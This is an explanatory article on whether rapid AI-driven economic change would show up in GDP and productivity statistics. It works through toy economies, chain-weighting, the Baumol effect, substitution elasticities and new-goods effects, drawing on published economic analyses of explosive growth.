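# Whether rapid AI-driven economic change would show up in GDP and productivity statistics

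## What the claim says and what GDP measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Its growth rate, adjusted for price changes, is the usual measure of how fast an economy expands. Some economists and AI forecasters expect AI that can do most human work to push the growth of world output to 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate, which they call explosive growth. A different claim is that the economy could change as quickly as those forecasters expect while the published growth figures still look fairly ordinary.

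In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the research group Epoch AI's review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) discuss the claim that AI could transform the economy very quickly while reported GDP growth stays far below 30% a year. They give two reasons someone might expect this. Statistical agencies could underestimate output, or they could measure it well but miss consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they did pay. For a free search engine, consumer surplus is the service's entire value to its users. Erdil and Besiroglu think the claim is unlikely to hold. Judging it requires some knowledge of how statisticians build GDP, most of which can be shown with a very small economy.

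### An economy with two firms

An imaginary economy has a mill, a bakery and one household that owns both firms and does all the work in them. In the first year, the mill, which grows its own wheat, sells flour to the bakery for $40. The bakery bakes 100 loaves and sells them to the household for $1 each. Total sales are $140, but GDP is $100 because flour is an intermediate good, something a firm buys and uses up in making something else. The price of the bread already includes the cost of the flour, so adding the flour sales would count the flour twice.

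Statisticians can reach the same $100 by adding up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other firms. The mill's value added is $40 and the bakery's is $60. They can also add up incomes, which total $100 if the household receives $60 in wages and $40 in profit. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, makes these calculations for the real economy. Its industry accounts trace the flow of goods between industries and give each industry's value added (BEA 2019).

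Firms buy much of their AI to make other things, as a bakery buys flour to make bread. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) point out in *Measuring the AI Economy* that most AI production therefore nets out of GDP under the standard rules. AI can still raise GDP by increasing the output of the firms that use it. If better flour lets the bakery bake more bread, GDP rises by the value of the extra bread. But if the mill ground ten times as much flour and the bakery's oven still held the same number of loaves, GDP would barely move.

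In the second year, the bakery sells 110 loaves at $1.10 each. Nominal GDP, which values output at that year's prices, rises 21% to $121. Part of that increase comes from the higher price of bread. To get real GDP, which tracks quantities, statisticians divide nominal GDP by a price index called the deflator. Bread is the only final good and its price rose 10%, so the deflator goes from 1.00 to 1.10. Real GDP is $121 ÷ 1.10 = $110 in first-year dollars, an increase of 10%.

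That calculation assumes that the loaf is the same in both years. Suppose the new loaf stays fresh for longer, and the household would pay ten cents extra for that. Then the price of bread of a given quality has not risen, so the deflator should stay at 1.00, and real GDP grew by 21%. Measured growth doubles even though the receipts are unchanged. Statisticians call this correction a quality adjustment, and they face the problem constantly. The research organisation RAND gives the example of a new smartphone that costs more than the old one but also has new features. When the agency misses such an improvement, it reports too much inflation and too little real growth.

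With more than one final good, someone has to decide how much each counts. The economist Philip Trammell sets out the usual rule. In the notation of Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, real growth in consumption is

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ,

where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its spending share, the fraction of all spending that goes to it. If a good takes 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. Real GDP follows the same logic with investment goods included. The weights move as spending moves, because agencies compute each period's growth with that period's own prices and multiply the results together (chain-weighting). So a good can become enormously more plentiful and count for very little, if people have stopped spending much on it.

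Productivity figures start from real GDP and inherit whatever is wrong with it. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. If the household worked 50 hours in both years, its labour productivity rose from $2.00 to $2.20 an hour at first-year prices, or 10%. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital).

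Suppose the firms also took old equipment out of storage in the second year, increasing the amount in use by 10%. Wages are 60% of income and profits 40%, so the extra equipment accounts for 0.4 × 10% = 4 points of growth and the unchanged hours for none. Measured TFP growth is therefore 10 − 4 = 6%. If the loaf was really better, output grew 21% and TFP grew 21 − 4 = 17%. Economists often read TFP as a gauge of technical progress, but failing to count an improvement in bread can lower it from 17% to 6%.

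### The 30% threshold

The 30% figure comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth above 30% a year in gross world product (GWP, the GDP of the whole world). Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far off "transformative AI" was. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had used the term for AI that drives GWP to grow at roughly 20 to 30% a year, and her estimates gave such AI a high probability by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss that, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible this century but far from certain.

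The 30% threshold is a round number, ten times the roughly 3% a year at which the world economy has grown since 1900. It also has a loose historical rationale. In the long-run data Davidson used, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be the next tenfold increase. The ancient figures are very uncertain, as Davidson says, and can't support a strong conclusion.

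Compounding makes the difference between these rates larger than it looks.

| Growth a year | Time to double | Output after ten years | Where this rate has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | Output per person in the richest economies since 1900 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | World output since 1900 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | The fastest sustained catch-up growth in East Asia |
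| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | Nowhere, for a large economy over a sustained period |

The usual comparison is China, whose GDP grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, by Davidson's figures. Forty years at that pace multiply output about 38-fold, an increase that would take just under 14 years at 30% a year. China was also a single country catching up with richer ones, so it could install machines and methods they had already worked out. The 30% threshold applies to the whole world, which has no richer economies to copy. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the gap less daunting, because Chinese growth reached about 15% at its one-time peaks and 30% is only double that.

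The table also shows that 10% growth in the United States, though far below 30%, would still be extraordinary by the standards of living memory. Forecasts from people in the industry vary widely. OODA Loop's *Will AI Soon Lead to Double-Digit Growth?* lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 15% a year, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* at 30% and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas at economic doublings in the 2030s, which would be 100% a year if they came annually. The claim that the statistics would not show the growth is much bolder for Douglas's forecast than for Amodei's.

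Forecasters get to such numbers mostly from standard growth models with one assumption changed. In those models people can invest output to get more capital, but they cannot invest it to get more workers, so extra machines eventually have nobody to run them and add less and less. AI that can do the workers' jobs removes that limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, illustrate this with the extreme case in which machines replace people perfectly. Output is then AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, B the output of a worker, and A the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Once machines vastly outnumber workers, the economy grows at about s × A, where s is the share of output that people invest. If a machine can build one copy of itself a year and its owners invest 30% of output, growth is 30% a year before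 wear and tear, without any new invention. Invention adds a second loop, in which more output pays for more AI researchers and their ideas raise A, so that the growth rate itself climbs. Full automation may not even be necessary. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, ran simulations with Epoch AI's GATE model in which growth could exceed 20% once AI had automated 30% of tasks, and 30% once it had automated somewhere between half and 70%. (They also called the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to come true, which is a fair indication of how literally to take it.)

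Given AI that can do nearly all human work, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth above one in three, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider it about as likely as not this century. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which real GWP exceeds 130% of its maximum over all previous years, which rules out a rebound from a disaster. They define output as the figures that statistical agencies produce under conditions at least as favourable as those in today's leading economies. If the world's output actually grew 40% in a year but competent agencies reported 8%, that year would not count as explosive growth by this definition.

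Erdil and Besiroglu are somewhat uncomfortable with that consequence. At the end of their discussion, they write that nobody cares about productivity statistics for their own sake, and that a failure of the statistics would not refute their thesis in any sense that matters. That is reasonable, but it changes the thesis from a claim about a published number to a claim about what that number usually represents, and they do not say how to test the new claim.

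People who bet on explosive growth have to rely on the published figure. In August 2026 William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and from Andrew Ho. Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier. The odds imply a 20% chance of such growth. The parties will settle the bet using BEA's series, and revisions after settlement will not reopen it. They also agreed to count only humans in "per person", in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. Under these terms, someone who was sure that AI would remake the American economy by 2033, but that BEA's figures would not show it, should bet with Moll.

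### Three situations that fit the claim

The world could end up with astonishing AI and 3% growth in quite different ways, and people who argue about the claim often have different ones in mind.

The published figure could be wrong. True real GDP, the number that perfectly informed statisticians would compute under the existing rules, could explode without the agencies seeing it because they miss improvements in quality. AI prices are an obvious place to look for such an error. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance falls by about 94% a year, while statistical agencies treat quality-adjusted declines of 20 to 30% as outliers. US spending on AI computing rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, from roughly $90 billion to $219 billion. Korinek and McKelvey assume that about half the computing goes to running models for users, and their estimated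 price decline implies that the real volume of that output grew about 39-fold in a year. If the price had fallen by 25% instead, the volume would have slightly more than tripled.

The gap is huge, but it matters less for GDP than its size suggests, for two reasons. First, as Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge, a model that scores better on a benchmark may not be worth proportionately more to anyone. Second, businesses use much of AI's output to make other products, as a bakery uses flour. An error confined to the price of flour makes the mill look less productive and the bakery more productive, but doesn't change total GDP. Errors in AI prices therefore affect GDP only where AI is sold to final buyers, or where statisticians also miss its effect on the quality of the products made with it. The relevant evidence for this version of the claim is how agencies build price indices, which products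 they miss, and how large their errors have been before.

Real GDP could also be measured correctly and still fail to track the transformation. Trammell's simplest example is an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music. But since they already have plenty of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and real growth falls from 5% towards 1% without any measurement error. Trammell distinguishes this "deep issue" from "mere measurement issues" such as late price data. A bigger budget for BEA would help with late data but wouldn't solve the deep issue. This version of the claim depends on how people shift their spending as they grow richer and new goods appear, and on the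 mathematics of the index itself.

Free services fall between these two cases, and the sources classify them differently. A free chatbot has no market price, so an agency that leaves its benefits to users out of GDP is following the definition correctly. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore treat consumer surplus as a separate argument from measurement error. Trammell classifies free goods under measurement, because statisticians could ask people how much money they would want in return for giving up the service and add that amount to GDP. The choice of category matters little as long as nobody counts the same missing value twice.

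The remaining possibility is that output grows slowly even though the technology improves quickly, in which case GDP accurately shows slow growth. A mill that grinds ten times as much flour doesn't lead to more bread if the oven is already full. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who says a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive". Computing power therefore grew by more than 40% a year for half a century, while the US economy kept growing at about 2%. Erdil and Besiroglu's review covers this possibility separately from its discussion of statistics, among the arguments that regulation, scarce inputs or slow automation would hold growth back. Evidence on it comes from how quickly firms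 and factories adopt AI and what still limits their production afterwards.

Jones's example also shows how hard it can be to tell the three cases apart after the fact. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of information technology's weak productivity record to agencies that were slow to include new products, which would mean the published figure was wrong. Trammell could answer that computing became so cheap that it lost its weight in the index. A growth rate of 2% is compatible with all of these accounts, but other evidence could help distinguish them. If agencies are missing growth because their price indices are poor, better indices should raise the measured growth rate, including for past years. If the index is sound but is the wrong measure to use, better price data will leave measured growth low, while the quantities of many familiar goods, measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, will rise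 sharply. If output is in fact rising slowly, those quantities should show no unusual growth outside the data centres.

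## Why goods that become abundant lose their weight in real growth

Real GDP growth weights the growth in each good's quantity by that good's share of spending. When a technology makes a good abundant, the good's quantity grows faster, which raises real growth. But its price also falls, and people may then spend a smaller share of their money on it, which lowers its weight. A boom in AI output could therefore add a lot to real GDP growth or very little, depending on how buyers respond to the lower price.

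Economists measure that reaction with the elasticity of substitution, ε. When a good becomes 1% cheaper relative to other goods, people buy about ε% more of it relative to the others. If ε is 1, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, and spending shares stay the same. If ε is above 1, the cheaper good's share of spending grows. If ε is below 1, its share shrinks, so the good has less weight in real growth as it becomes more abundant.

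### Software and haircuts

Suppose an economy produces only software and haircuts. Households initially spend half their money on each, and ε is 0.5. Software output then doubles every year while the number of haircuts grows 2%. At this elasticity, households will buy twice as much software per haircut only if its relative price falls to a quarter, so each such doubling halves spending on software relative to haircuts.

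| Year | Software's share of spending at the start | Real growth with start-of-year weights | Real growth by BEA's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 36% |
| 2 | 34% | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | 21% | 22% | 15% |
| 4 | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| 6 | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

With start-of-year weights, growth in the first year is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 2% = 51%. In the sixth year it is 0.033 × 100% + 0.967 × 2%, or about 5%. Software output is still doubling every year, but by the tenth year real growth has fallen almost to the 2% growth rate of haircuts.

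This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Goods whose production improves slowly take a growing share of spending and hold down overall growth, even when nothing is mismeasured. Haircuts, for example, become more expensive without changing, because barbers could leave to work in software. Barbershops have to raise wages to keep up with software firms, and they pass the cost on to customers.

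### Which year's prices

BEA used to value every year's output at the prices of a single base year. In the software economy, measured growth would depend heavily on which year BEA picked. At first-year prices, output after six years is 33 times its starting level and still growing 97% a year, because every new program is valued at the price software sold for when it was scarce. At prices from the end of the sixth year, the same output grows by 15% in total, or 2.3% a year.

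Computers created this problem in the US accounts. BEA had always known that its growth estimates were sensitive to the base year, but computer prices fell so fast that the choice became hard to defend. An old base year made recent growth look too fast, and moving it forward lowered the growth rates BEA had already published.

In 1996 BEA switched to chain-weighting. For each pair of adjacent periods, it calculates growth at the earlier period's prices and again at the later period's, then takes the geometric mean of the two. For the first year of the software economy, the two calculations give 51% and 22%, so the mean is √(1.51 × 1.22) = 1.36, or 36% growth. When the yearly growth rates are chained over six years, output reaches 2.3 times its starting level. Nearly all rich countries now use some form of chaining.

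### Does real GDP only track what technology leaves alone?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the falling weights make GDP nearly useless for judging technological change. Wentworth (2021) begins *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* by noting that US real GDP has grown about 6-fold since 1960, yet the equivalent of a laptop or smartphone in 1960 would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income, if anyone could have built it at all.

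Wentworth imagines an economy in which people consume three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. Then a better way to make brass cuts its price to 10 cents, and brass consumption rises to 15 units. At the old prices, output grows 200%, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it grows 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Wentworth argues that because long-run GDP series use recent prices, goods whose prices have collapsed hardly count in hindsight, and "real GDP growth mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized".

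He concludes from this that GDP could look smooth whether or not there had been a sudden jump in AI, so its smooth history is not good evidence that AI will transform the economy smoothly, though people often cite it as such. After a jump, statisticians would compute GDP at the prices that held afterward. Some goods would surely not have become abundant (he suggests paintings by the old masters), and those goods would dominate the figures.

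Commenters on the essay raised two objections. One was that chaining deals with part of the problem. Wentworth's argument depends on statisticians revaluing past output at later prices, which chained figures don't do. For apples and brass, BEA's formula gives growth of 102%. In the software economy, the 36% for the first year would never be revised, and decades later the curve would still show a hump lasting about five years. Wentworth had noted the American switch to chaining in the essay and granted that under it a boom in one sector does raise growth for a few years, but he still thought the lesson held for long periods.

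Whether Wentworth's argument holds depends on the good's share of spending when its boom begins. If households had initially spent 2% of their money on software instead of half, the first doubling would have raised growth with start-of-year weights from 2% to 4%, and the second would have raised it to 3%. A hump that small is hard to distinguish from an ordinary business cycle. So Wentworth is right about technologies that transform a small part of spending, including most of the information technology he had in mind. But AI that could do most human work would affect most spending at once, and chained GDP would show a very large hump.

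The other objection was that a low weight is often correct. A commenter gave the example of wine made in 2058. Nobody can produce a bottle today at any price, and in 2058 a bottle will presumably cost a few dollars. Measured by the cost of production, that is an infinite improvement, but nobody would say it had transformed the world. A price reflects what one more unit is worth to a buyer. If people have so many transistors that another billion would make almost no difference to them, another billion should add almost nothing to growth.

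The same commenter pointed out that a revolutionised good doesn't have to lose its weight. If ε were 1 in the software economy, households would keep spending half their money on software forever, and BEA would report 43% growth every year. Wentworth conceded that his rule applies only where prices fall by more than quantities rise, that is, where ε is below 1. He also agreed that GDP at 1960 prices would be no better as a measure of well-being. But he maintained that it is the right figure for judging how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, and by analogy how strange the future would look to us. That is a reasonable question, but answering it this way means counting each of the billions of transistors in a phone as if someone would have paid the 1960 price for it.

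### When GDP tracks benefits exactly

The second objection has a mathematical counterpart. Erdil and Besiroglu consider CES preferences, under which ε is the same whatever quantities people consume. The benefit that people get from quantities c₁, c₂, … is then

U = (c₁^ρ + c₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

Buyers divide their spending so that each good's price is proportional to the benefit of one more unit, which here is proportional to cᵢ^(ρ−1). Spending on a good is its price times its quantity cᵢ, so it is proportional to cᵢ^ρ, and the good's share of total spending, σᵢ, is cᵢ^ρ divided by the sum of cⱼ^ρ over all goods. With these shares, the growth formula gives exactly the growth rate of U. Under these preferences, real GDP and benefit therefore grow at the same rate no matter how unevenly technology improves.

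In the software economy, U grows 35% in the first year, compared with the 36% that BEA would report. The figures differ slightly because prices keep changing during the year, while the proof assumes that statisticians update the weights continuously. After six years, U is 2.2 times its starting level, although software output has risen 64-fold. Because people also want haircuts, even unlimited growth in software alone could not have more than doubled U.

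So with CES preferences, if software improves enormously but measured growth is ordinary, people's gains are ordinary too, and GDP captures them. The proof relies on prices, which only show how people rank bundles of goods, so a doubling of U need not mean that people are twice as happy. It also assumes a fixed list of goods, with no new inventions, and people who divide their spending in the same way however rich they become.

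Erdil and Besiroglu use the result to ask how far people's liking for human service could hold growth back. Some people may always want a human teacher, therapist or chess champion. Suppose that only humans can do a fraction f of all tasks, and that AI makes everything else unlimited. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−ε)).

This is the total gain over the transition, so the annual growth rate depends on how long it takes. The first three columns below are from Erdil and Besiroglu, and the other two convert the gains into steady annual rates.

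| Tasks only humans can do (f) | ε | Total gain | Growth a year over 10 years | Growth a year over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 8-fold | 23% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 32-fold | 41% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.33 | 89-fold | 57% | 16% |
| 25% | 0.71 | 128-fold | 62% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.71 | 3,200-fold | 124% | 31% |

Erdil and Besiroglu regard the top row as pessimistic. They think f is more likely between 5% and 10% and ε around 0.7, and conclude that this argument is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Even in the top row, they say, growth would be explosive if the gain came within a decade. That is slightly generous, because an 8-fold gain must arrive in under eight years to average 30% a year. But it would have to take 70 years to average only 3%, so under these assumptions the Baumol effect cannot keep growth near today's rates unless the transition is very slow.

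The table assumes that the workers whom AI displaces all move into the human-only tasks and are just as productive there. With f at 25%, four times as many people end up doing those tasks, which accounts for most of the 8-fold gain. If the displaced workers retire or can't do the remaining jobs, the exponent in the formula falls from 1/(1 − ε) to ε/(1 − ε). The 8-fold gain then shrinks to 2-fold, and the 32-fold gain to 3.2-fold. A doubling amounts to growth of 7% a year if it takes ten years, but only 2.3% if it takes 30, which is about the current US rate.

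Unlimited output of everything AI can make is also a strong assumption, as Erdil and Besiroglu say about a similar calculation for production. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computers could run the equivalent of at most 100 million human workers. In their review, they also consider a case in which humans keep a quarter of all tasks (f = 25%) because nobody trusts AI to do them unsupervised. They accept that this, with ε of about a third, could quite plausibly prevent explosive growth.

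### Weak links in production

The same mathematics applies inside firms, with tasks in place of goods and ε measuring how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tasks are usually poor substitutes for each other. Conversable Economist cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986, as the standard illustration. A failed seal destroyed the shuttle, and better engines would not have helped.

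Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model on this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, growth can stay limited even when machines do nearly every task, because the tasks left to people constrain everything else. Growth can still explode if machines do all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since tried to put numbers on the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year. Each time machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on the remaining ones. In a simple version of the model, this raises output per worker by the rate at which the human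 share falls, divided by (1 − ε). With their preferred ε of 0.3, that is 1.7% ÷ 0.7, or 2.4% a year.

That is close to what happened, and Erdil and Besiroglu's table rests on the same calculation. Cutting the human share from 67% to 19% yields about a 6-fold gain, which the American economy spread over 73 years. Each halving of the work left for people raises output by the same proportion, so going from 90% automated to 95% has the same proportional effect as going from 80% to 90%. Machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1950 without any lasting rise in the growth rate, and if AI continued the process at the same pace, the growth figures could remain equally undramatic for decades.

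Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks today while nothing else changed. For software, which is about 2% of GDP, their formula gives a GDP gain of 2% when ε is 0.5 and less than 1% when it is 0.3. For half of all paid work, which is about a third of GDP, the gain at 0.3 would be less than 20%. In both calculations, the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and were equally productive there, the same model would give a gain of about 48% in the second case, which is still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

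These results depend heavily on ε, and the evidence for 0.3 is mixed. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks cannot exceed the elasticity between capital and labour. For the latter, they cite a survey that arrives at 0.3 and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a different survey, with a range of 0.45 to 0.87. If ε were 0.75, infinite productivity in a third of GDP would multiply output by 3.4, even with the displaced workers idle.

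Jones and Tonetti's other piece of evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. They read the fall as a sign that ε is below 1. It probably is, but the fall by itself is much too small to support a figure of 0.3. With ε at 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks for computers to do, a thousandfold increase in computing relative to everything else would divide its share by about ten million. The actual share fell by less than a third. Jones and Tonetti's model can accommodate this because it assumes that machines keep taking over new tasks as they get cheaper at the old ones. The small fall also counts against the strong version of Wentworth's rule, because computers became far cheaper but kept most of their weight as people found new uses for them.

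The automation figures are even less reliable. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and judge how automated each one was in past years, a measurement they call "heroic". On their baseline figures, machines in private business have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

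They use the model to simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth climbs only to 2.5% by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. In slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives a newer figure of 13% for 2040. The fast scenario starts from growth of over 4% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are probably too early even if its assumptions are right.

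If people instead keep 5% of tasks forever, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output 3.6-fold at an ε of 0.3, by Jones and Tonetti's formula. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti assume that this rate is 0.5% a year, which is lower than the growth the United States reports now.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the pace. The author expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. He or she argues that a low ε between human and machine tasks will no longer matter once the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy. The model supports that reasoning, because its growth explodes when machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti's data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent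 AI.

But the author allows that care of dementia patients and professional sport might stay human without slowing anything that industrial expansion needs. This matters for GDP because real GDP weights tasks by what people spend on them, whether or not industry needs them. If households came to spend nearly all their money on human carers and athletes, measured growth would be close to the growth of care and sport, even while robots doubled the number of factories every year. There would be a burst of very fast measured growth first, unless those services already took most of people's spending or the shift towards them took decades.

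## How new goods can slow measured growth even under full automation

In the examples so far, growth stalled because machines could not supply something people wanted, such as care by another human being. Measured growth could stay low even if machines made everything. The technology that automates production may also make new goods possible. If people shift their spending to new goods whose supply grows slowly, real growth slows.

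This would not matter much under the CES preferences that Erdil and Besiroglu used, because real GDP and people's benefit always grow at the same rate. The same is true of a wider family of preferences that includes CES, but outside that family the two growth rates can differ.

### Homothetic preferences

People with homothetic preferences divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Someone who spends 10% of a $20,000 income on food would also spend 10% of a $2 million income on it, if prices were the same. A benefit function U describes such preferences if it doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles.

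Trammell proves the general result for an economy in which everyone has the same homothetic preferences. As in the CES case, each good's price is proportional to Uᵢ, the benefit of one more unit, so spending on a quantity xᵢ is proportional to Uᵢxᵢ. Because U doubles when all quantities double, these terms add up to U itself, by a theorem of Euler's. The growth formula becomes

g = (U₁x₁g₁ + U₂x₂g₂ + …) / U.

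Each xᵢgᵢ is the increase in the quantity of good i, so the numerator is the total increase in benefit, and g is the growth rate of U.

U depends only on what people consume now, so the order in which goods become abundant doesn't affect where real consumption ends up.

Nobody's preferences are homothetic, though most models of long-run growth assume they are. Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Economists have known for decades that non-homothetic preferences are a problem for real GDP. *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement* (Hillinger, 2002) quotes a 1974 warning in which Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy called homotheticity a "Santa Claus hypothesis".

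### An invention that lowers growth to 1.5%

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows what can go wrong in an economy with two goods. Everyone has the benefit function

U = log(x₁) + x₂.

Each additional unit of good 1 adds less value than the one before, while each unit of good 2 adds 1. People consume everything they produce. The growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 30% a year means a 35% increase over a year, and a rate of 100% means a 2.7-fold increase.

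At first only good 1 exists. Its quantity grows 2% a year, and so does real GDP. When people have one unit each, someone develops a technology that fully automates production of everything the economy would ever have made without it, and also makes good 2 possible. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows 30% a year, and a unit of each costs the same. People value a unit of good 2 more than a second unit of good 1, so they use all the extra capacity to make good 2. Real GDP grows 30% a year. By the end, each person consumes one unit of good 1 and about 66 units of good 2.

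Productivity in good 1 then starts growing 100% a year, while productivity in good 2 stops improving. The price of good 1 falls as fast as its quantity rises, so good 1 still accounts for 1/67 of spending. Real GDP therefore grows 1.5% a year (100% ÷ 67), which is less than before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, growth would have gone from 2% to 30% and then to 100%.

The 1.5% is less absurd than it looks, because under this benefit function a year's growth in good 1 is worth as much to people as one more unit of good 2, and they already have 66 units. It is odd, though, that in the economy without good 2, a year of 100% growth in good 1 adds exactly as much benefit, yet statisticians would report it as 100% growth. The rates differ because real growth measures the year's gain relative to the value of everything people consume, and good 2 has made that total much larger.

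With other preferences, growth could fall further. If there were a limit to how much people could benefit from good 1, its share would keep shrinking, and real growth would fall to zero even if the growth of good 1 accelerated without limit.

### The same start and end, with different growth

The order of events can also matter a lot in this economy. Suppose the last stage lasts seven years. By the end, the quantity of good 1 has risen 1,100-fold since automation, people have 66 units of good 2, up from none, and real GDP has grown 74-fold.

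Suppose instead that good 1 had its boom first, and that someone invented good 2 only afterwards. Real GDP would grow 1,100-fold while good 1 was the only good, and then another 67-fold as good 2 spread, for a total of about 73,000-fold. Both histories begin with the same consumption and end with the same consumption and relative prices, yet a statistician with perfect data would find about a thousand times as much growth in the second history.

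In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell describes an alternative United States that is identical to the real one in 1950 and in 2025, but where goods arrive in a different order in between, with the iPhone coming out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. He says that unless everyone has the same unchanging homothetic preferences, chain-weighted growth over the 75 years could be any number, depending on the history. Differences in taste are enough to cause this. Real GDP rises more if output of each group's favourite goods grows quickly while that group has the money to bid up their prices than if it grows while the group is poor.

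That result shows what is possible, but realistic histories may differ much less. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) works through a milder case, in which three countries begin and end in identical conditions but their statistical agencies would find annual growth rates between 2% and 3.5%. Over 50 years, an economy would grow 2.7-fold at the lowest rate and 5.6-fold at the highest.

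Going back to the prices of a single base year would remove this path-dependence but bring back the distortions that led BEA to switch to chain-weighting. Trammell remarks that if somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, real GDP at today's prices would rise enormously, even though people would gain only free orange juice.

### Food and string quartets

The two-good example assumes that people never tire of good 2. Trammell's economy of food and string quartets, in which real growth falls from 5% towards 1%, does without that assumption. People can tire of anything in it. The benefit from consuming a quantity c of good i is

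uᵢ(c) = ūᵢ + (c + c̄ᵢ)^(1−θ)/(1−θ), with θ above 1.

Here ūᵢ is the most benefit the good can provide, and the constant c̄ᵢ makes the benefit zero when consumption is zero. If θ is 2 and ūᵢ is 1, the formula simplifies to c/(1 + c). One unit then gives half the possible benefit, and ten units give 91%.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) presents a version in which people divide their working time between food and music. Output per worker rises 5% a year in food and 1% a year in music. Suppose each person can have ten units of food when someone invents the quartet, and that quartets are at first slightly too expensive for anyone to buy.

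| Years after the invention | Food's share of spending | Real growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 52% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 75 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 7% | 1.3% |

Over the century, real GDP grows 11-fold. Without the invention of the quartet, it would have grown 132-fold, all of it food. But 132 times as much food only raises people from 91% to 99.9% of the maximum benefit they can get from eating. On a scale where that maximum is 1, their total benefit after a hundred years is 1.00 without quartets and 1.16 with them. Trammell and Jones add that treating GDP as a measure of production instead of welfare does not help, since the world with much higher GDP is still not the better one.

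Measured real GDP would not recover if the music stopped. In Trammell's essay, the supply of food does not depend on whether anyone plays quartets. If people lost the quartets after some years, they would have exactly as much food as if they had never had them. But real GDP would have grown more slowly while they had music, and would fall when they lost it, so it would end up permanently lower than if the quartets had never existed.

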